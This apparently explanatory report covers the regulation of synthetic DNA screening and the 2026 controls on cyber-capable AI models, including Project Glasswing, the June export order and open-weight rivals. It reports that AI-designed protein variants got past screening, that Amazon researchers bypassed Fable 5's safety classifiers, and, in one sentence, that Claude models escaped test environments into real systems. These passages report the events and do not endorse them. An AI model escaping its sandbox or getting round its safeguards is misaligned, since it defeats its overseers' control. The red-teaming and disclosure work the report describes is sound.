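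If the expert is still concerned, the company investigates the customer. It may ask what the DNA is for and check that the laboratory exists and does that kind of work. An odd payment method or delivery address is a warning sign. The company can then ship the order, refuse it or contact the FBI. Members of the industry's main association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, promise to sell DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine research laboratories and to keep records for eight years.

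Customers worry that the checks will expose their trade secrets, and biosecurity experts worry that a database of dangerous sequences would show attackers what to order. A free system called SecureDNA, which began at MIT, tries to solve both problems by encrypting the order and the database and comparing them without decrypting either.

### Why screening stayed voluntary for so long

In June 2006 *The Guardian* reported that one of its journalists had bought a fragment of smallpox DNA under an invented company name and had it posted to a house in London. The fragment was harmless, at 78 letters out of a genome of about 185,000, but many suppliers were not checking their orders. Later that year a US government advisory board recommended common, compulsory standards, but 20 years later the government had still not put any into effect.

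One reason was a bad experience with an earlier law. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to make smallpox virus without permission, with a sentence of 25 years to life. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the virus used in the smallpox vaccine. DNA companies feared that they could commit a serious crime by filling an innocent order, and seven of them formed an association in 2006 partly to prevent more laws of this kind.

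Officials also doubted that they could write a better law. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded in 2010 that nobody could reliably tell from a sequence alone whether it was dangerous. A group of federal agencies had preferred voluntary guidance because they could update it quickly and would not need a new regulator. The government published that guidance in 2010 and did not revise it until 2023.

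The price of synthetic DNA kept falling but the pay of the experts who review screening matches did not, so their pay took up a growing share of the price. In 2009 two of the largest suppliers proposed a fully automatic check that would have been faster but less thorough. They dropped the idea within months after critics objected, but a supplier that skipped screening could still charge less than those that did it. Members of the Stationers' Company got a monopoly in return for policing the press, whereas a DNA company that screens its customers gets higher costs and perhaps some protection from lawsuits.

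By 2015 most of the industry was following the guidance anyway, according to a study that Epstein and colleagues cite. The study suggested reaching the remaining suppliers indirectly, by requiring federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen. President Biden's administration adopted the idea in 2024. In May 2025, just after the rule was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a replacement by August. The replacement came 15 months late, and in the meantime some researchers did not know which rules applied to them.

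### Horsepox and the two smallpox stocks

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination wiped it out, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980. Laboratories in Britain and South Africa gave up or destroyed their stocks over the next few years. Since about the end of 1983, only two laboratories have had official permission to keep the virus, one in Atlanta and the other now in Siberia. This makes it one of the most concentrated capabilities in the world, and governments have argued for decades about whether to go further and destroy both stocks. In 1996 the WHO's member states agreed to destroy them in 1999, but they have repeatedly postponed doing so.

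In 2017 the public learned that David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA. The project cost about $100,000. Horsepox is not known to harm people, and Evans wanted it for vaccine research. But many scientists had thought that viruses of this family were too large and awkward to make from synthetic DNA. Epstein and colleagues judge that the same approach would probably work for smallpox, whose genome has been public since the 1990s, though nobody is known to have tried it.

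The synthesis of horsepox changed the argument over the two stocks without settling it. People who want to keep the stocks say that destroying them would no longer ensure that nobody could obtain smallpox, and that scientists need the live virus to test drugs and vaccines. Opponents can reply that scientists could remake the virus if they needed it. The risk of a leak has not changed. The last person to die of smallpox, Janet Parker, caught it in 1978 in a building in Birmingham, England, that housed a smallpox laboratory. In 2014 staff at a US government site in Maryland found forgotten vials of the virus in a storeroom.

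Destroying the remaining smallpox stocks still looks justified as a way to prevent accidents, but it would no longer bring its main security benefit. The WHO tells all laboratories other than those holding the stocks not to keep more than a fifth of the smallpox genome. The effectiveness of that rule now depends largely on whether the companies that sell DNA check their orders, and in 2017 no country required them to.

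### The rules in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the replacement policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it will work. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more letters with an approved system, verify its customers and report flagged orders.

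Under the 2024 rules, suppliers mostly certified their own compliance. The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now approve and test the screening systems. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Villages in Tokugawa Japan faced shared punishment for the misuse of guns, which gave neighbours a reason to watch each other, and colleagues at a university may now do the same.

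The policy takes full effect in October 2027 but does not cover private buyers. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would require screening by every company that sells synthetic DNA in the United States. A similar bill is before the House. In June, leaders of American DNA companies and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

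Most other countries have either done less or gone further only on paper. The table draws on the Nuclear Threat Initiative and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026).

| Place | Rule | Who has to follow it | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Condition of research funding | Recipients of federal life sciences money, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Issued, in full force from October 2027 |
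| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | In use |
| European Union | Proposed law, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue | Every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Under negotiation, adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Proposed law | Private companies too | Stalled by a dispute over genetically modified organisms |
| China | No national rule | Nobody, though some large suppliers screen voluntarily | None announced |

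Under the British guidance, suppliers should verify a customer's identity for every order and ask regular customers to update their details every 18 months. The European Commission wants a binding law because EU countries have different rules or none at all. EU ministers agreed a position on part of the wider biotechnology package in 2026, but ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive* shows that this part was a companion law on modified microbes and organs. The screening rules are in the main regulation, which is further from adoption.

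### What AI protein design exposed

Screening software identifies dangerous sequences mainly by their similarity to known ones. AI tools can now design new versions of a protein, and a new version might do the same thing as the original but have a quite different sequence.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues, 2025) tested how serious this problem was. The team, which included scientists from Microsoft and DNA companies, used open-source AI to design more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins. heise online's *Study* reports that they ran these variants through four commercial screening systems and that thousands got past.

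The team told suppliers and screening companies before it told the public, and worked with them on a fix. According to GlobalSpec, the updated systems caught 97% of the variants that seemed most dangerous. The test took place on computers and nobody made the proteins, so it is unclear how many would have worked. A new protein that resembles nothing in the databases would be harder to catch. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called predicting such proteins a significant challenge for the future.

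Other scientists normally need a paper's data to check its results, but here the data could have helped someone get a dangerous DNA order past screening. Wittmann and colleagues gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva that also gives away screening software. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard. Applicants say who they are, where they work and why they want the material, and a committee of experts decides how much they may see. Approved applicants sign an agreement on how they will use it. The plan also allows IBBIS to make material public once it is no longer dangerous.

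This is vetted access to information, with a gatekeeper outside the state. The journal *Science* accepted the arrangement in place of full publication. It suits this case well, because few people have a good reason to want the data and waiting a few weeks does them little harm. But the AI tools used in the study are freely available, and a capable team could produce similar data. The arrangement probably gave screening companies some time to update their systems, much as Anthropic and OpenAI hoped to give banks and hospitals time when they withheld their findings on cryptography in December 2026.

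### Do controls on ingredients prevent attacks?

For explosives, the best evidence is a handful of cases in which a seller or warehouse worker noticed something suspicious and reported it. In 2004 staff at a London storage depot told police about a customer with a surprisingly large amount of fertiliser. Police secretly replaced it with something harmless and later arrested the plotters. In 2011 a chemical supplier in North Carolina reported a suspicious order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas. The FBI found he was planning to build bombs, and he is now serving a life sentence.

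In both cases, the police stopped the plot by acting on a report. By contrast, Norway's security service received Anders Breivik's name in connection with a purchase of chemicals from abroad and did not follow it up. In July 2011 he bombed government offices in Oslo, using fertiliser he had bought legally as a farmer. The bomb killed eight people, and he shot 69 more the same day.

Bans on particular chemicals have a weaker record because bombers switch to others. The authorities in Northern Ireland restricted certain fertilisers in the early 1970s, but the IRA kept making large bombs from other products. After Afghanistan banned a common fertiliser in 2010, smugglers brought it in from Pakistan, and many bomb-makers switched to a different industrial chemical. Organised groups with experienced bomb-makers can adapt like this. A lone beginner may not manage it, or may choose a knife or a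 vehicle instead. Such attacks are not always less deadly, since a man driving a lorry killed 86 people in Nice in 2016.

Even this rough comparison is impossible for synthetic DNA, because nobody is known to have used it in an attack. Epstein and colleagues describe three views of screening among experts. One group considers it largely for show, since universities already supervise research. A second values it mainly as protection for the industry, which one disaster could ruin. A third fears that AI will let far more people engineer a pandemic, and wants every order in the world checked.

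Some history supports the sceptics. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists, tried for years to make biological weapons and failed, although it killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Much of the skill needed to make biological weapons comes from laboratory practice. But AI models can now guide a beginner through some of that, so Aum's failure is less reassuring than it used to be.

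Attackers may also not need synthetic DNA. According to the FBI, the anthrax in the letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a US Army laboratory, and the culprit was one of its scientists. Commenting on the new American policy in Wang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without ordering any.

In a study published in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt sent disguised orders connected with the 1918 influenza virus to 38 DNA suppliers, and 36 were willing to fill them. The Gene Synthesis Consortium called the test misleading because the orders came from well-known laboratories at MIT, which the companies had been right to trust. That is a fair defence of the customer checks, but not of the sequence checks, which should have prompted someone to ask about the orders.

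Suppliers outside the system are probably a bigger weakness. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal that more than 80% of companies screen their orders and customers by 2030. If exactly 80% did, and never made a mistake, a buyer who approached three companies at random would still have about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of finding one that does not screen. Shared reporting improves the defenders' odds, because any company that does screen might alert the police. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep outsiders unsure which suppliers are lax. The American policy will make that harder because it comes with a public list of certified suppliers, although honest buyers do need to know where they can shop.

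Two rough estimates suggest that the American policy will directly reach about a quarter of world demand. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States makes 30–40% of purchases worldwide, and *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reports that about three quarters of American customers have federal funding (0.35 × 0.75 ≈ 26%). The indirect effect should be larger, because foreign suppliers that want those customers will have to meet the standard. Some already screen. The Chinese companies BGI and Tsingke belong to the Gene Synthesis Consortium, although China does not require it. But a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Mehta and Hopkins also warn that strict rules could favour large companies, which can afford to comply, over small ones.

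Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, could remove the need for an outside supplier. The new policy requires these machines to block any job that an approved screening system has not cleared, with limited exceptions for offline work. This moves the point of control from the sale of DNA to the sale of the machine. The requirement applies only to new machines, and Gronvall points out that many older ones are already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back but does not require it.

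Even with these gaps, screening is cheap compared with the harm that one engineered epidemic could do, and it hardly inconveniences most biologists. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, RAND, 2026) recommends the same approach for AI, guarding the inputs that turn a capability into harm. The immediate problem is that NIST has to write the standards, test the screening systems and keep the list of dangerous sequences up to date, and the policy makes all of this depend on available funds. Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that the agency has a lot to do in very little time and may not get the budget for it.

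## AI models in 2026: vetted access, a government recall and open-weight rivals

The committee at IBBIS decides who may see one set of dangerous data. In 2026, American AI companies began making similar decisions about whole models, starting with those unusually good at finding software flaws. Such models can help a bank repair its systems or help a thief break into them.

### Two ways to choose the defenders

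On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company did not release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 others that maintain important software. These organisations could use the model to search their own programs and open-source ones for flaws, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

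The early finds included a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use it to crash a machine just by connecting. Another flaw, in the video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

A week later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) described a programme for a much larger group of thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Those who passed the strictest checks could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI did not think any company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", so it wanted to rely on identity checks and other objective criteria, automated as far as possible.

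The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, objected that Anthropic, a single company with limited staff, was choosing which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. If it overlooked the software that runs a hospital, the patients would bear the consequences of a decision they had no say in.

But starting with a short list made sense, because fixing a flaw in Windows or Linux protects everyone who uses it, including people who will never have access to the model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. It also accepted that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such tools eventually.

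The two programmes have since become more alike. On 6 October Anthropic opened a scheme that security teams can apply to join, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of its three levels of access. Anthropic had suggested in April that an independent body might be better placed to run the work in the long term, but it still decides who gets access.

### Flaws found, confirmed and patched

A 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Outsiders cannot check most of these, because companies usually keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it, but the record for open-source software is more detailed.

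Anthropic's own scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects had found 23,019 possible flaws by then, of which the model rated 6,202 as serious. Experts, most of them from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies who maintain the software, and they had patched 75.

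The next table counts flaws of every severity. The May figures for reports and patches come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) keeps up to date.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
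| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

In June, Schneier (2026) responded to the May figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He complained that almost nothing had been patched, that something about the data looked "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details.

Anthropic had a reasonable excuse for withholding details of the flaws. By convention, a finder gives maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and many of those periods had barely begun. The company also publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. When it later reveals the details, anyone can check them against the fingerprint. This makes it hard to invent a finding afterwards, but the fingerprint doesn't show whether the flaw matters.

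By November, the excuse about timing was less convincing. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, went through the public list of fingerprints and found 7,349 entries, including 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic's figure of 629 is higher, apparently in part because it includes every patch Anthropic knows of, even those the maintainers did not announce.

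Anthropic also reports that outside reviewers confirmed 94% of the findings they checked. That figure includes real flaws that were already reported or that maintainers do not intend to fix. It excludes 3,225 findings, almost two thirds of all Anthropic's reports, that the company sent to maintainers without an independent check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Stenberg had examined 34 of them by early November and found that 19 were not security flaws and six were real but minor.

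Companies that fix their own code have done much better. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser and fixed them all. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, customers patched over 2,100 flaws with a weaker model that anyone could buy. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*, reports that Microsoft's monthly updates grew from a record 570 fixes in July to about 972 in September. Many of those flaws may have had nothing to do with Mythos. The open-source dashboard therefore probably understates what the programme has achieved. These results also suggest that paid engineers with authority over their own code matter at least as much as the quality of the model.

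### Why slow patching limits a head start

A head start helps defenders only to the extent that people fix flaws before attackers catch up. Once a flaw is found, someone has to confirm it and explain it to the maintainers, who have to write and release a fix that users then have to install. AI has greatly sped up the search for flaws. Most of the later steps still depend on people, many of them volunteers, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

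The dashboard allows a rough estimate of the queue. In the 164 days between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws, about 21 a day, and maintainers patched 532, or about three a day. That left 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch. At the same pace, clearing them would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic reported nothing more:

4,458 ÷ (532 ÷ 164) ≈ 1,374 days

This estimate is surely too pessimistic, because some of the reports are duplicates or mistakes and Anthropic does not hear about every patch. But even if only half of the outstanding reports need a fix and maintainers are patching twice as fast as the dashboard shows, clearing the queue would take about 11 months. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months.

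Simple counts of flaws don't reflect how serious each one is. One of the patched flaws was in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, and could have let a criminal set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. Fixing it mattered more than fixing hundreds of minor flaws. A sensible programme deals with the most serious flaws first, and Anthropic says it does. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, so a short head start can still be very useful for the worst ones.

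Users then have to install the patch. WannaCry spread in 2017 through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Schneier (2026) points out in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that many systems never get updates and some cannot receive them. He expects AI to favour defenders eventually, as programmers use it to remove flaws from software before releasing it, but only after a more dangerous period.

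Anthropic has tried to shorten the queue by letting maintainers scan their own projects and by paying for some of the extra work. It also plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter deadline presses maintainers to work faster, but if they miss it, attackers can read about an unpatched flaw two months sooner than under the 90-day convention.

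### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to trusted Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 was available to everyone. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored users' requests and Fable's responses, and blocked anything that looked like help with an attack. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious, so they also blocked a good deal of harmless work.

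Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to either model. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that American export law lets the department impose such a requirement immediately by sending a company an *is-informed letter*, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. The department had often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

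Export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a *deemed export*. The letter therefore covered a Canadian living in Chicago as well as one in Toronto. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign engineers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that evening that the company was switching off both models for everybody, including Americans. The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, and the order allowed no time to build one.

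The department justified the order by citing a power to put temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a rule against exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither fitted the case very well. The rule concerns particular countries, but the department applied it to every foreigner in the world.

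The bigger novelty was treating remote use of a model as an export. Someone who uses Fable online receives its answers but never the model itself. The department had said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written three days after the order, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) still considered the legal basis plausible, because the definition of controlled technology is broad enough to cover some of what a model produces. A customer with staff in Canada sued, but the order lasted only 18 days, which gave the courts little time to settle the matter.

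### Two accounts of the trigger

Both sides agree that researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that the government learned of it. They disagree about how much the workaround mattered and how Anthropic responded.

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He also said the bypass made a cyberweapon usable, and he accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. In his account, the government issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort.

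Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said that the bypass had turned up only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that no tester had found a way to disable Fable's safeguards across a wide range of attacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Fable had also written code to demonstrate one of the flaws. The company repeated the exercise with its own older, weaker models, OpenAI's models and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

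That is strong evidence that this result gave attackers nothing new, although Anthropic ran the tests itself and had reason to want that answer. It is weaker evidence that officials had nothing to worry about, because a bypass that produces something trivial today might produce something worse after more work, and the government had only just learned that the safeguards could fail. Anthropic also says that testers at the Commerce Department's AI centre agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's experts were much less alarmed than the secretary's letter implied.

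Some people suspected a political motive for the June order. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that nobody had explained why the government singled out one company, and that the government could end the speculation by publishing its reasons. But two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI also limited its newest model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Hostility to Anthropic may have made the order harsher, but the government was clearly worried about more than one company.

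### Partial relief and the return of 1 July

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed off. The less restricted model came back first because it had few users and they had already been vetted. A gatekeeper that knows its users can reopen access for some of them, but a service open to the whole world can do so only if it can tell people apart.

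The state had taken over part of the job of controlling access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The judges in Daniel Bernstein's case had objected to similar discretion over encryption licences in 1999.

The department lifted the whole order on 30 June, and both models returned the next day, though Mythos 5 returned only for its approved American users. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

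Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and to warn officials quickly about serious bypasses. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating bypasses. A bypass would score higher if it gave attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use or was easy to find. The Amazon finding would probably have scored low for new abilities, since older models could do the same thing, but in June the two sides had no agreed scale for rating it.

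Anthropic did not object in principle to government power over releases. Days before the order of 12 June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after an independent assessment, with protection against arbitrary or political decisions. The order relied on evidence that the government did not publish, and left Anthropic with no set procedure for responding.

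### A rule that never applied and a voluntary order

The United States had tried a more systematic approach in January 2025, in the last days of President Biden's term. The AI Diffusion Rule divided the world into three groups. Companies in 18 friendly countries and territories could buy advanced AI chips with few limits, most other countries faced caps, and countries such as China and Russia stayed largely shut out. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models.

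It did not cover open-weight models, and it exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. This was a sensible concession, since a licence is pointless for something people can already download. The exemption also meant the controls would cover fewer closed models as open models improved.

The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, citing the burden on business and the harm to innovation. Critics of the rule also thought that countries facing caps would turn to Chinese suppliers.

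*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026, tried a voluntary approach. The director of the NSA uses secret tests to decide which models are capable enough at cyberattacks to need special handling. Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches, which addresses the bottleneck that Glasswing had exposed.

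A clause in the president's order bars reading it as authority for compulsory licensing of new AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department required licences for two such models. The department relied on export law, so the requirement did not formally conflict with the order, but a developer who had read the order could hardly have expected it.

The three measures controlled different things. The Diffusion Rule covered exports of chips and weights. The June letter went further and restricted who could use a model that stayed on Anthropic's computers. Such access is the easiest of these to shut off, because one company can do it in an evening, but also the easiest for customers to replace if another company or an open-weight model offers something similar.

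### How foreign users and rivals responded

Rivals quickly made that point. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, report that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders. The next day, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promised its customers frontier capability without the risk of export controls.

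Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these releases as a response to the order, but only the marketing can have been, because nobody trains a large model overnight. Their essay also reports that on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch between models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of traffic among the leading models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, and it was probably due more to low prices than to fear of Washington.

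The fear is still reasonable, as it was for governments that had relied on GPS. A business that builds its products on an American model now knows that it can lose the model in an evening, possibly without explanation. Downloading an open-weight model removes that risk, even if the model is somewhat worse. Each new recall would give customers another reason to accept the lower quality.

### How far behind open-weight models are

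The value of vetted access depends on how long outsiders take to get the same capability elsewhere. For some tasks, they may have had it from the start. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort describes a test in which the security company Aisle gave small, cheap open-weight models the software flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The models reproduced much of Mythos Preview's analysis.

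Schneier and other sceptics cited this result widely, but it proves less than it seems to. *Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* points out that Aisle had shown its models the relevant code, with context and hints. Mythos Preview had usually worked without such guidance, and recognising a flaw in one short passage is much easier than finding it among millions of lines.

A better reason for doubt came from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. According to Schneier, it found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding flaws, and by mid-May anyone could use GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, so Anthropic did lead in April, but its lead over its closest competitor may have lasted only a few weeks. OpenAI can still monitor how people use GPT-5.5 and block those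 who abuse it, which nobody can do with a downloaded model.

In October the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated how far models without such supervision lag, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Six to seven months before mid-October is mid-March to mid-April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the estimate holds for that model, attackers with enough computing power could have had something close to it by the autumn. By 2 November, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

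The delay applies only to a fixed level of capability, since the leading companies' models have also improved. Vetted access can therefore give defenders perhaps half a year with each new level, and they need to use that time for repairs.

Governments have also started to test open-weight models. British and American evaluators have assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Such assessments can help defenders know what to prepare for, but they cannot lead to a recall like the one in June.

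### The dispute over distillation

American officials say that Chinese companies have narrowed the gap partly by *distillation*, training one model on the answers of a stronger one. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch, because the stronger model supplies worked examples. Developers everywhere use distillation, often on their own models, to make smaller and cheaper versions.

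On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models to build competitors. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

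How much vetted access slows rivals depends on why the gap between American and Chinese models is small. A developer needs a great many answers to distil a model, and can collect them far more easily from a product on general sale than from one that only a few hundred checked organisations may use. If distillation is the main reason for the small gap, vetted access hinders rivals as well as criminals, and rivals should take longer to match restricted models than they took to match earlier ones. If Chinese laboratories would have made the same progress through their own research, restricting access would delay them much less. The public evidence does not settle the question, and American and Chinese companies each have an obvious interest in claiming credit for the Chinese models' success.

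### Who had access in December

By the end of 2026 the companies had become more cautious about general release. OpenAI restricted the release of its newer security model, GPT-6 Cyber. In May Anthropic had hoped to release models of Mythos's class to everyone in the near future, and in June it did so with Fable 5. But on 30 November Dario Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

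Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future models internal, and some think training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

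Anthropic had learned from experience that a model in internal testing can still get out. Its *Security* page lists three cases in which a Claude model got out of a test environment and into real systems, and OpenAI has disclosed escapes by its own models. An internal model also helps outside defenders only if the company shares what the model finds.

The 5 December announcement of cryptographic weaknesses is an example of partial disclosure. Both companies withheld their methods, and Anthropic says it consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to newer *post-quantum* standards, which use different mathematics originally chosen to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) shows that eight large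 technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the advice the day the NSA issued it.

Withholding details is easier to defend here than it was for Glasswing, because a bank can switch to a new standard without knowing what is wrong with the old one, whereas a maintainer has to know what a flaw is to repair it. Knowing which algorithms are affected would still help the bank decide what to replace first. Outsiders also do not have to rely entirely on the companies' word. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

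If OpenAI and Anthropic found the same weaknesses, someone else could soon find them too, and even the announcement helps a rival a little by confirming that there is something to find. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the companies' statement as a strong sign that no disaster is imminent.

Switching standards will take most organisations far longer than installing a patch, because the computers at both ends of a connection have to support the new standard. Switching also protects only future messages, so someone who recorded encrypted traffic years ago can still decrypt it once the weakness becomes known. Organisations that keep the old algorithms enabled for older equipment may stay exposed for a long time, as many websites did with export-grade keys until 2015.

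## The argument over restricting dangerous AI capabilities

The companies that held back their strongest AI models in 2026 judged that the benefits of a delay outweighed the drawbacks. Some people want to go further and keep the most dangerous capabilities from ever spreading widely, while others think holding them back does more harm than good. The broadest argument for control predates these models and applies to every kind of technology.

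### The vulnerable world hypothesis

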